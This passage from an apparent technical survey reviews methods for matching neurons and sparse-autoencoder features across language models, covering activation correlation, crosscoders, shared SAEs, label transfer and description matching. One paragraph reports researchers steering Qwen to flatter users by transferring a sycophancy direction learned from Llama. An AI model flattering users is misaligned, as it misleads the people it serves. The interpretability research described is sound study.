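In layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian was about four times the rate for English paraphrases. One feature, described as "political leaders", missed a Serbian sentence in Cyrillic about Hu encouraging developing countries to avoid an old path.

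The comparison between Serbian and English somewhat favors English. Karne chose the features because they were active on an English and a Russian version of the sentence, so they were likely to be active on other English or Russian versions. Serbian didn't have this advantage, so Karne treats the gap as an upper bound.

The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem, because neither version of the Serbian sentence played a part in the selection. In layer 16 the miss rates were almost equal. In layer 53 the rate for Cyrillic was 1.35 times the rate for Latin, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48. The two versions mean the same thing, so meaning can't explain the difference. Karne suggests that the features are less reliable on forms of text that were rarer in training, which fits the order of the languages. English makes up 40–45% of the pages in a large web archive,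 Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%, and most Serbian text online is in the Latin alphabet. But nobody outside Google knows exactly what Gemma was trained on, so Karne's explanation remains an inference.

Karne recorded a feature as active only if it was active at the last token of the sentence. A feature for Olympic athletes might respond to an athlete's name but be inactive by the end, which would count as a miss. A related feature might also be active instead in the other language. Overall, the sets of active features changed relatively little between the two alphabets, with an average overlap of 0.73 (the number of shared features divided by the number active in either version).

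Neuronpedia had descriptions by Claude Sonnet and by Gemini Flash Lite, and both gave almost the same ratio of miss rates between the alphabets. Karne takes this as a sign that the fault lies in the features rather than in one explainer. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The descriptions served only to filter the features, and leaving out the filter made no clear difference, so the miss rates would still have been similar if the two explainers had written quite different descriptions.

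The miss rates show that a description can fit its exemplars and still leave out an important limit. Karne checked a sample of the missed features by hand and found their descriptions largely accurate for their strongest excerpts. "Political leaders" was accurate but didn't mention that the feature was less reliable in Serbian. Two models with different amounts of Serbian in their training data could each have a feature for political leaders and respond very differently to Serbian news. The pattern held for two smaller Gemma models, but Karne has not tested descriptions in other model families.

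### Biased exemplars and biased explainers

These errors come from the exemplars. If all the exemplars are in English, no explainer can tell from them whether a feature also responds to Serbian. An explainer may also tend to describe a given set of exemplars in its own way. Researchers have suggested or illustrated several such tendencies, but these are harder to measure than errors that come from the exemplars.

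Two explainers can describe the same excerpts differently. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, descriptions by Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini were less similar to each other than Gemini's descriptions from different draws were. The two explainers had nearly the same average simulation scores (0.74 and 0.75 on Pythia, 0.67 and 0.71 on Apertus), but the ICC of about 0.5 means that they often did well on different features. GPT-4o-mini also tended to write longer descriptions. When the researchers limited both explainers to ten words, simulation scores fell for both on Apertus and hardly changed on Pythia.

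These measurements show that explainers differ, but not which kinds of description each tends to give. One suspected tendency is to describe a topic when the unit responds to particular letters or words, as in the earlier descriptions of the "ab" neuron in terms of stability and the "Stark" feature in terms of authority. These examples don't show how often the mistake happens, or whether another explainer would have made it. The prompt may also contribute, because OpenAI's instructions forbid lists of example words, which makes it awkward to describe a neuron that responds to a few unrelated words.

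Broad wording is better documented. Many OpenAI descriptions, for instance, contain "related to". But GPT-4 wrote all of them, so they don't show whether the cause was GPT-4 itself, its prompt or the excerpts it was shown. The excerpts do affect how broad a description is. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly are specific but miss much of what it responds to, while descriptions based on excerpts from the whole range of activations can be too broad.

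The prompt can also change how long an explainer's descriptions are. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to describe the same SAE features with two common prompts. The median description was 55 characters long with OpenAI's format and five excerpts, and 139 with a format based on EleutherAI's and 20 excerpts. Part of this difference may come from the number of excerpts.

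The explainers' preference for English concepts is so far only a suspicion. Karne's results would look the same without it, because the miss rates depend on when the features are active. A direct test would be to give an explainer excerpts from several languages and check whether its description still fits only the English ones. Karne suggests multilingual exemplars as a remedy but has not tried them.

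People are not a neutral standard either. In the BERT study, one annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets. The annotators saw different sets, which may explain some of the difference, but Bolukbasi and colleagues also list annotator error as one cause of the illusion.

Comparing models with a single explainer and prompt doesn't remove these habits, but it at least applies them to both models.

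### Descriptions with a fixed syntax

Boggust and colleagues propose to reduce such differences by replacing English sentences with a small formal language. They call its expressions semantic regexes, after the regular expressions that programmers use to search for patterns in text. The basic elements match an exact string (a symbol), any form of a word (a lexeme) or any member of a category (a field). One can put them in sequence, offer alternatives, mark a part as optional or restrict the whole expression to a certain context:

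| Expression | Text it matches |
|---|---|
| `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| `[:field color:]` | Names of colours, such as "red" and "blue" |
| `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` | A politician's surname after a title |
| `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | Names of colours in political text, such as "Green" in "Green Party" |

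In semantic regex notation, the explainer must specify whether a feature responds to a word or to a topic, which an English description can leave open. For instance, two features in different layers of Gemma-2-2B were active on the token "Advertisement". Their English descriptions were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", and the second could also refer to banners or logos. Both features had the same semantic regex, `[:symbol Advertisement:]`.

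The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write the semantic regexes from a short definition of the language, a few examples and ten excerpts per feature. They tested 100 features per layer from one SAE for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma-2-2B, and compared the results with English descriptions from the two common prompts. They conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as English, but the statistical support for this is uneven. Semantic regexes were no more than 5% worse on clarity for all three SAEs, but the researchers report the same for detection and responsiveness on only one SAE each. Semantic regexes did better on several measures when compared only with descriptions from OpenAI's prompt.

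To measure consistency, the researchers described each of a smaller set of GPT-2 features five times from different random excerpts and counted how often the descriptions were identical. They were identical for 33.6% of semantic regexes, 12.2% of descriptions from OpenAI's prompt and none from EleutherAI's prompt. The test favours short descriptions, because two long sentences can mean the same thing without matching word for word. Still, identical descriptions are easier to find, because an ordinary text search works without an embedding model or a similarity threshold.

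So even the semantic regexes failed to match about two-thirds of the time. One reason is that the language allows several ways to express the same pattern. An explainer may write `[:symbol fruit:]` for one feature and add a second symbol, "Fruit", for another, because the rules don't specify whether capital letters matter. The categories can also be as vague as English. A feature that responds to famous names such as Taylor Swift was described as `[:field musician:]`, but a reader might expect that feature to respond to "guitarist".

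The researchers also asked 24 AI experts to use the descriptions. For each of 12 features, participants wrote three phrases that should activate it and one similar phrase that shouldn't. For nine of the features, they separated the two at least as well with semantic regexes as with English descriptions. One feature was active on times followed by "p.m.", and everyone who saw `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included "p.m." in their phrases, while one participant who saw the English description took it to mean any time in the evening. But short semantic regexes sometimes left out too much. Given only `[:field days of the week:]`, many people wrote a single word such as "Monday", which barely activated a feature that responds to days within full sentences.

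A common notation can't make up for missing or misleading exemplars. If the two explainers of feature 7114 had used it, they would probably have written `[:symbol {:]` and `[:symbol assistant:]`, which would make their disagreement clearer but wouldn't resolve it. The notation also works badly for units with many meanings. For one highly polysemantic feature, GPT-4o-mini listed "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and other strings, all supposedly in the context of syntax. Boggust and colleagues tested only SAE features. Neurons are more often polysemantic, so they would probably get more descriptions like this one.

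## Matching neurons by their activations

Descriptions vary with the explainer, the prompt and the text sample, so it is useful to be able to match neurons without them. One can run two models on the same text and look for neurons that are active at the same tokens.

### The most correlated neuron in the other model

The standard procedure records the activations of every neuron in both models on a large sample of text. For each neuron i in model A, it then finds the neuron in model B with the highest correlation:

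m(i) = max over j of r(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the list of neuron i's activations at every token, bⱼ is the corresponding list for neuron j in model B, and r is the Pearson correlation. The simulation score uses the same formula, but with simulated activations in place of a second neuron's.

Suppose that each model has two neurons and the text is "After lunch, Maria took penicillin":

| | After | lunch | , | Maria | took | penicillin |
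|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A, neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Model B, neuron 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model B, neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 of model A has a correlation of −0.42 with model B's neuron 1 and 0.97 with model B's neuron 2, so it is matched to neuron 2. Both seem to respond to the word after a comma. Neuron 2 of model A, the drug neuron, has correlations of 0.70 and −0.25 with the same two neurons, so it is matched to model B's neuron 1, which is also active on "lunch" and "took". The drug neuron may have no real counterpart in model B, but the procedure always returns a best match, so researchers need to know how high the best correlation would be without a true counterpart.

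If the models have different tokenizers, the two lists of activations must first be aligned. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, give the example of "1989", which may be one token in one model and "198" plus "9" in another. Their program compares "1989" with "198" and, because they differ, extends the shorter piece until the two match. It then keeps only the activation at the last token of each piece, here "1989" and "9". This method completely aligned 99.2% of 1,000 texts for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

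*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended the procedure to four models with different tokenizers. In 93% of cases, a single token from each model already matched. The exceptions were mostly in scripts such as Khmer and in long strings of digits. The discarded activations are probably a larger problem, because a neuron that responds to "198" but not to the "9" after it would seem inactive.

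### Neurons that recur across seeds

Gurnee and colleagues avoided the tokenizer problem by comparing five GPT2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. They computed the correlations over 100 million tokens of the Pile.

For a baseline, they multiplied the activations of each layer in the other model by a random matrix. This replaces the layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, much like the rotation that Bau and colleagues applied to an image classifier. If single neurons had no special role, the mixtures should match as well as the neurons do. The excess correlation is the difference, averaged over the other four models:

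excess(i) = average over models of [ best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixture ]

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" counts a neuron as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. In one GPT2-medium model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT2-small. Larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but size can't be the only reason for the difference, because Pythia-160M is also small.

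Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, and it greatly affects how many neurons pass. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* repeated the analysis on five GPT-2 Small models and found that 11.3% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6. A neuron can also fail despite a good match. If its best correlation is 0.7 with a neuron and 0.3 with a mixture, the excess is only 0.4.

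Neurons that had a match in one model usually had one in the others. For each universal neuron in GPT2-medium, the correlation with its best match was computed in each of the other four models, and the highest and lowest of these four correlations differed by only 0.105 on average. Matching neurons also tended to be in the same layer.

Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons with a single meaning. To sort them into families, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test marks the tokens that have some property, such as containing a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation this property accounts for. The main families were:

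| Family | What activates the neurons | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or part of a word, including neurons for 18 of the 26 letters | Mostly the first two layers |
| Previous-token | The token before the current one, such as a comma | Mostly layers 4–6 |
| Position | The token's position in the text | The first three layers |
| Syntax | Grammatical properties such as negation or plurals | All parts of the network |
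| Semantic | Topics and contexts, such as places in Japan or medical abstracts | – |

Most of these neurons do something simple. Activation matching therefore favours the kind of neuron that automated descriptions handle best, and both methods are likely to miss polysemantic neurons.

The GPT2-medium models also resemble one another in ways that don't depend on matching individual neurons. In all five, neurons that promote a particular set of tokens become more common from about the middle of the network onwards. In the last layers, neurons that suppress such a set outnumber them.

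### When universal neurons appear and what they do

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* followed its five models through training, measuring activations on 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons was 4.7% a quarter of the way through training, 5.6% halfway and 5.7% at three quarters. Over 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and the figure was over 90% in the last two layers.

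Setting the outputs of a layer's universal neurons to zero raised the model's loss far more in the first layer than in any other. This may be because many universal neurons there identify particular words, and later layers depend on this information.

Setting all the other neurons to zero, about 94% of the feed-forward neurons, reportedly had little effect on the model. That would be remarkable if literally true, and it needs independent confirmation.

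Gurnee and colleagues changed only the seed, the smallest change they could make, to get a rough upper limit on how many neurons would match after larger changes. Models from different companies differ in much more than the seed, so probably well under 5% of their neurons have a close counterpart.

### SAE features in Pythia and Mamba

SAE features match across models much better than neurons do. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size. Instead of using attention, Mamba carries information forward in an internal state that it updates at each token, and it has no exact equivalent of feed-forward neurons. The two models were convenient to compare because they use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text.

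The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. They then ran both models on a million tokens and found the most correlated Mamba feature for each Pythia feature. To measure how much of the mismatch comes from other sources, they also compared Pythia with a second Pythia model trained from a different seed, and compared two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model.

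| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| SAE features, same Pythia model, new SAEs | 0.81 |
| SAE features, Pythia with a different seed | 0.76 |
| SAE features, Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia's neurons and the closest equivalent in Mamba | Almost no similarity |

Retraining the SAEs on the same model lowers the average from a perfect 1 to 0.81. Using a new seed for the model lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. The 0.02 figure may be slightly too low, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many features to choose from.

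Wang and colleagues inspected pairs of features at different levels of correlation. Pairs with a correlation close to 1 were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. Pairs between 0.3 and 0.8 often shared a complex theme, but the two features responded most strongly to different examples of it. Features with a best correlation below about 0.2 mostly had no recognisable meaning. GPT-4o's ratings of each feature's complexity and consistency supported this pattern.

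If this is right, most unmatched Pythia features are noise from training, not concepts that Mamba lacks. Correlation would also not directly measure similarity of meaning, because two complex features with a correlation of 0.5 may match in meaning as well as two comma features with a correlation of 0.98. To account for this, Wang and colleagues compared each feature's best correlation in Mamba with its best correlation in the second Pythia model. For more than 60% of features, the difference was close to zero.

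The experiment did not include an untrained model as a control. Heap and colleagues found many single-token features in models with random weights, so some of the best matches might have appeared even if Mamba had not been trained.

### Crosscoders

The methods so far first find the units of each model and then pair them. A crosscoder instead learns one list of features for both models at once. At each token, it approximates the activation vectors of both models with the same feature activations f but different directions:

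x(A) ≈ f₁d₁(A) + f₂d₂(A) + …

x(B) ≈ f₁d₁(B) + f₂d₂(B) + …

(This leaves out the constants.) Feature 1 in model A corresponds to feature 1 in model B by construction, so there is nothing to match. The length of a feature's direction in each model shows how much that model uses it:

relative norm = ‖d(A)‖ / (‖d(A)‖ + ‖d(B)‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means that almost only model A does.

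Training favours shared features because they reduce the error in both models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the features for each model and fixed their directions in the other model at zero. They trained this version on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and trained another version on GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model.

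A shared feature has a single activation for both models, so we can't use a correlation to test whether the models agree. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user and found the shared features with the most similar directions in Llama. They then combined the corresponding Qwen directions using the same weights. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user in a similar way, so the shared features preserved enough information to transfer the behaviour from Llama to Qwen.

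To check the features reserved for one model, the researchers trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to translate each feature's direction into the other model. Claude Opus 4.1 then rated how similarly the original and translated directions changed the two models' responses, from 1 (different) to 5 (identical). The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. A Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism both received the maximum score of 5.

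Most of the features assigned to one model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. This is expected, because the design reserves 5% of features for each model however much the models differ. The results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared with all three random seeds, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared with only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that calling a feature exclusive to Qwen means only that Llama has no single direction corresponding to Qwen's. Llama may still have the concept.

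### One set of features for four models

Ognev and colleagues trained a similar system, SharedSAE, on four models with one to two billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. SharedSAE has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active at each token. Each model has its own encoder, so one can see which features a model activates without running the others. During training, SharedSAE selects the active features using all four models together half the time and one randomly chosen model the other half. It is also trained to reconstruct each model's activations from the feature activations of the others.

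Because each model can run alone, one can measure how closely two models' activations of the same feature match. The median correlation was 0.785. When the researchers trained a separate SAE for each model and paired the features afterwards, the median best correlation was 0.43. Two SAEs trained on the same model reached 0.77. Of the 50 tokens that most activated a feature in one model, typically 37 were also among the top 50 in another, compared with 15 for features paired afterwards.

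Some of this agreement is a direct result of training the models to agree. In an earlier version, removing the requirement to reconstruct the other models lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. The models still chose features jointly in that test, which may have inflated the 0.70 as well. SharedSAE shows that a common set of features can describe these four models, but not that each model would have arrived at those features independently.

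The 0.43 for separately trained SAEs is much lower than the 0.74 for Pythia and Mamba, although retraining an SAE on the same model gave similar results in both studies (0.77 and 0.81). The models compared in the first case may differ more from each other than Pythia and Mamba do, since those two share a tokenizer and training data. Differences in method may also explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues searched every layer for a match, while Ognev and colleagues used one layer per model, and one study reports averages and the other medians.

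### Carrying labels over to a new model

If an activation match is good enough, a label written for one model may also be useful for another. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) start with an SAE for Gemma 2 2B whose roughly 16,000 features already have descriptions. They call this labelled set a concept atlas. To interpret a new model, they run it and Gemma on the same 500,000 pieces of text and record each unit's highest activation in each piece. This avoids having to align tokens, but it discards where in the text the unit was active.

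The result is two tables of numbers, S for the new model's neurons and C for the labelled features, with one row per text. The best of the five methods they tested, Orthogonal Procrustes, finds the matrix T that minimises

‖S − C Tᵀ‖², subject to T Tᵀ = I

The constraint makes T behave like a rotation. Each row of T expresses one neuron as a weighted mixture of labelled features, so a neuron doesn't have to match a single feature. To find neurons for chess, one looks for the neurons whose rows are most similar to the atlas feature for chess. In three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the top neurons were active on text about chess moves or chess software.

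Puri and colleagues tested this on 454 neurons from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using Transluce's descriptions. For each neuron, they generated text from its description, recorded which atlas features the text activated, and translated the result back into a ranking of Llama neurons. The score is the average of 1 divided by the correct neuron's rank, so it is 1 if the correct neuron always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Orthogonal Procrustes scored 0.97 and plain correlation 0.25.

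The task was easier than the score of 0.97 suggests. The researchers kept only neurons for which the generated text worked reliably. They also apparently compared the correct neuron only with the other selected neurons, not with all 14,336 in the layer, since the reported chance level of 0.015 is what one would expect with 454 candidates.

In another test, they ranked texts by how strongly they should activate an atlas feature, using only the new model's neurons. The average precision, which is high if the texts that activate the feature come first, was between 0.36 and 0.49 for the ten layers tested across several models. The chance level was 0.046, and plain correlation reached 0.16 to 0.24. The translation therefore preserves a good deal of information about when a feature is active, but far from all.

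If a Gemma feature in the atlas has the wrong label, the new model's neurons that are matched to it will get the wrong label too. A neuron that responds to something missing from the atlas will still be matched to a mixture of labelled features.

### What the correlation misses

A neuron in one model may correspond to several in another. For example, one neuron might be equally active on 4,000 colour words in a very large text, while another model has four neurons that each respond to a different 1,000 of them. Together, the four reproduce the first neuron exactly, but its correlation with each of them is only about 0.5. The first neuron would probably not count as universal under Gurnee and colleagues' threshold.

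Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate neurons within a single model, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text. Tiny differences may determine which duplicate correlates most with a neuron in another model. Few of the duplicates had nearly identical weights, so they may respond to the same common inputs but to different rare ones.

Rare inputs hardly affect the correlation. If two neurons are equally active on the same 1,000 tokens in a million, and one is also active on another 50, their correlation is still 0.98. Those 50 tokens could all be in Serbian, or have a meaning unrelated to the other 1,000. A high correlation on a general sample therefore doesn't rule out a second meaning in one of the neurons.

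Small samples can also make a feature look exclusive to one model. Ognev and colleagues classified their features by how many models used them on at least 0.1% of tokens. Of the features that only one model seemed to use in a sample of 20,000 tokens, 22% still appeared exclusive in a sample of 100,000. Another 36% were shared between models, and the rest fell below the threshold in every model. Switching the text from educational web pages to Wikipedia barely changed the researchers' measures of agreement.

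Finally, matching neurons by maximum correlation could pair a neuron that promotes year tokens with one that suppresses them. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that neurons that suppress a set of tokens are active far more often when the next token is in that set. Neurons that promote those tokens are probably active then too. Comparing the tokens that the two neurons' output weights favour would reveal the mistake.

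SharedSAE provides some evidence on how often a feature has the same effect in different models. It scored each feature's description separately in all four models. Scores for how well the description fits the text that activates the feature had a correlation of about 0.92 between models. The correlation was only 0.37 for faithfulness, which measures whether strengthening the feature makes the model write about the concept. Faithfulness scores may be noisier, which would lower the correlation even if the effects were the same. In the examples examined, strengthening a shared feature moved every model towards the same concept, unless the feature detected a particular token.

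## Matching neurons by their descriptions

To match neurons by their activations, researchers must run both models on the same text and, if the tokenizers differ, align the tokens. If the neurons in both models have already been described, they can skip these steps and look for neurons with similar descriptions. Few experiments have tested whether neurons paired this way are counterparts, and nearly all of them used SAE features.

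### From two lists of phrases to a list of pairs

The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe every neuron in both models.
2. Convert each description into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning.
3. For each neuron in model A, find the neuron in model B with the most similar embedding.
4. Keep the pair if the similarity is above a threshold.

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings u and v but not on their lengths:

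cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose an embedding model with only three dimensions converts "text about medicine" into (2, 1, 0), "names of drugs" into (2, 2, 1) and "words after a comma" into (0, 1, 3). The similarity between the medicine and drug descriptions is 6 / (2.24 × 3) = 0.89. The similarity between the medicine and comma descriptions is 1 / (2.24 × 3.16) = 0.14.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, and the gap can be much smaller. Unrelated descriptions had similarities above 0.8 in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, so researchers have to set the threshold separately for each embedding model.

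It also has to be stricter than one might expect, because every neuron in model A has so many candidates. If model B has 100,000 neurons and one random pair in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, a neuron without a counterpart still has a 63% chance of finding at least one false match. To reduce this to 10%, only about one random pair in a million may exceed it. (This assumes that the candidates are independent, which is only roughly true.)

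A language model can also judge whether two descriptions mean the same thing. Two models with 100,000 neurons each have 10 billion possible pairs, which is too many to judge individually. A researcher might instead use embeddings to select the five best candidates for each neuron in one model, then have a language model judge those 500,000 pairs.

Neither method can distinguish between neurons with identical descriptions. If 50 neurons in model A and 40 in model B have the description "commas", there are 2,000 pairs with a similarity of 1. At most 40 of these can be correct if each neuron has no more than one counterpart. A one-to-one matching algorithm would return 40 pairs but choose them arbitrarily.

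### What makes the method attractive

The main cost of description matching is writing the descriptions, which has to be done only once per model. At the $0.046 per neuron that Transluce paid for Llama, describing 100,000 neurons would cost about $4,600. Comparing 100,000 descriptions with another 100,000 takes only about 10¹³ multiplications if each is embedded as 1,000 numbers, whereas correlating the neurons' activations over 100 million tokens takes about 10¹⁸. When a third model comes out, researchers can describe its neurons and compare them with those of the first two models without running the first two again.

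Descriptions are also easy to search. *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models* (2024) labels each neuron with terms that are frequent among the sentences that activate it most, and notes that one can invert these labels to list the neurons for each term. With such lists for two models, one can quickly find every neuron labeled "medicine" in each. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* began its comparison of face-selective units with a similar search.

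Searching descriptions works best for finding candidate matches. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where users can search the labels of SAE features from astronomy papers. A search for "black holes" finds several features, including ones for intermediate-mass black holes, energy extraction from rotating black holes, superradiance and gravitational-wave recoil. Someone looking for the counterpart of another model's black-hole feature would still have to choose one of these, or conclude that the two models divide the subject differently.

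### Role-sensitive neurons

Units that respond to the role a prompt assigns to a model seem well suited to description matching. Prompts like "you are an expert" work similarly on many chat models, and "expert role" would be a natural label for a unit that responds to them. In *Role-Sensitive Neurons*, Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found such units in Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, but they did not use descriptions to find them or to compare the models.

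Each model was told that it was either an expert or a non-expert in the subject and given multiple-choice questions with the extra option "I am not sure". The instruction-tuned Llama chose this option for 44.8% of questions as a non-expert and 6.9% as an expert. The role mostly changed how often the model answered, since its accuracy on the questions it did answer was about the same (69.3% and 67.2%).

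To find the units responsible, they took the questions on which the two roles led to different answers and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. For each entry i of this vector, they calculated the average difference between the roles:

Δᵢ = average over questions of [ hᵢ(expert) − hᵢ(non-expert) ]

They kept the 0.5% of entries with the largest positive or negative differences in each layer, which is about 20 of 4,096 in Llama. These "neurons" are entries of the residual stream, not hidden units of an MLP layer, so the results do not directly apply to the neurons that OpenAI and Transluce described.

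The units do affect Llama's answers. When the researchers added four times the average differences to the selected entries in layers 11 to 19, the non-expert's abstention rate fell from 44.8% to 3.7%. Changing randomly chosen entries left the rate at 43.4%. Subtracting three times the differences raised the rate to 65.1%. Adding the differences also raised overall accuracy from 38.7% to 63.2%, mainly because the model answered more questions. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell slightly, to 65.5%.

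Huang, Hsu and colleagues repeated the procedure on each model and found a similar pattern, with the roles diverging most in the middle layers (11–19 in Llama, 14–21 in Mistral and 17–25 in Qwen). Adding the differences made all three models more likely to answer. These results are evidence that groups of units in the three models have similar effects, but the researchers did not pair any individual unit in Llama with one in Mistral or Qwen.

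They also transferred the differences from each instruction-tuned model to its base model. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the base model abstained in the non-expert role, followed by its accuracy.

| Base model | Unchanged | With differences from the base model | With differences from the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 61.2 / 20.7 | 42.6 / 29.1 | 7.4 / 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.9 / 3.3 | 84.4 / 8.5 | 23.6 / 34.3 |
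| Qwen3-8B | 18.3 / 57.0 | 0.8 / 67.2 | 0.1 / 68.0 |

The tuned model's differences worked better than the base model's own, especially in Llama and Mistral. The researchers take this as a sign that the mechanism probably already exists after pre-training and that instruction tuning sharpens it.

This transfer needs no matching because tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually keeps the units in the same order, so entry 500 of the tuned model corresponds to entry 500 of the base model. Llama and Mistral do not share starting weights, so a transfer between them would first require matching or translating their units.

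Descriptions might not provide one. The usual explainer receives the excerpts on which a unit is most active, but the researchers chose these entries because their average value changes between two prompts. An entry could change reliably with the role and still reach its highest values on something unrelated, such as question marks. To label the entry as role-sensitive, the explainer would probably need pairs of prompts that differ only in the role, and the entry's value on each prompt.

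### The same role in different tokens

Differences in chat format are a further obstacle. Chat models receive a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, and a chat template specifies how to mark who wrote each message. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example derived from OpenAI's Chat Markup Language, in which each message begins with a special token followed by the name of the role. Many other templates exist, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that different model families mark the same role with entirely different sequences of special tokens.

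Suppose two neurons in different models are both active where the chatbot's reply begins. If the first model's chat template uses the word "assistant", the explainer might describe its neuron as "the word 'assistant' after a formatting marker". If the second model's template uses a special token with no recognisable word, the description might be "a formatting token between two paragraphs". The neurons have the same function, but comparing their descriptions would probably not reveal this. Neurons with different functions could also be wrongly matched, for example if one is active at the start of the user's message and the other at the start of the chatbot's reply, but both are described as "formatting tokens".

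One remedy would be to replace each template's markers with the same plain phrase, such as "the chatbot's turn begins", before showing the exemplars to the explainer. The researcher should still test the neuron on the original tokens and on ordinary text, because the substitution could hide, for example, that the neuron responds to the word "assistant" in any context, including "the assistant manager".

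A unit's function can carry over to a new prompt format even if its description would not. Huang, Hsu and colleagues found their role-sensitive units in Llama using one prompt format, then tested them in a chat template with the role in the system message. Adding the same differences reduced the non-expert's abstention rate from 18.0% to 0.3%.

### Giving a feature its match's description

One way to test whether two descriptions are interchangeable is to swap them and measure how well each predicts the other unit's activations. O'Neill and colleagues ran this test in only one direction, with SAE features from two subject areas.

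They used one OpenAI model to embed about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts, then trained separate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on each set. GPT-4o labelled each feature after reading the five abstracts that activated it most and some random ones that did not activate it. GPT-4o-mini then read the label and predicted whether the feature was active on six other abstracts, three of which activated it. The score is the correlation between GPT-4o-mini's confidence and the correct answers.

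For eight astronomy features about machine learning, the researchers found the machine-learning feature with the most similar direction and scored the astronomy feature again with that feature's label:

| Astronomy feature | Closest machine-learning feature | Cosine similarity of directions | Activation similarity | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | CNNs and applications | 0.39 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
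| Generative adversarial networks | Generative adversarial networks | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Transformers | Transformer architectures and applications | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Artificial neural networks | Artificial neural networks | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Artificial intelligence | AI applications in diverse domains | 0.61 | 0.45 | +0.02 |
| Automation and machine learning | Automation in computational processes | 0.90 | 0.77 | −0.47 |
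| Gaussian processes | Gaussian processes in machine learning | 0.59 | 0.54 | +0.03 |
| Regression analysis | Regression techniques and applications | 0.81 | 0.53 | −0.01 |

The average change was only −0.07, which O'Neill and colleagues see as a sign that both SAEs learned some of the same features. But nearly all of the loss comes from two features, and the largest loss is for the pair with the most similar directions and activations. The two features for artificial neural networks have almost no activation similarity, yet swapping their labels caused no loss.

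The test was probably too easy to show that the features correspond. Most astronomy abstracts have nothing to do with machine learning, so almost any label on that subject would help GPT-4o-mini pick out the right ones. The label "transformers" might have done quite well for the artificial neural network feature. Checking this would require scoring each feature with the other seven features' labels as well. The correlations are also imprecise because there were only six abstracts per feature.

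Ten pairs of features had the opposite problem. Their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 and their average activation similarity was 0.91, but their labels had little in common. In one pair, the astronomy feature was labelled "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and the machine learning feature "Subgraphs and their representations". O'Neill and colleagues observe that the labels in several of these pairs have similar wording but different meanings. Both features in this pair might respond to parts of a larger whole, or to words that begin with "sub".

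The labelling procedure makes such disagreements likely. GPT-4o received only abstracts from the SAE's own subject and a prompt to name highly specific concepts from that subject. Even two identical features would have received one label about astronomy and one about machine learning. This suggests researchers should use the same text and a neutral prompt for both models.

The researchers could compare the features' directions because both SAEs take vectors from the same embedding model as input. Two separately trained language models don't share a vector space, so these results are at most weak evidence of what would happen with them.

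### Do matched features have similar labels?

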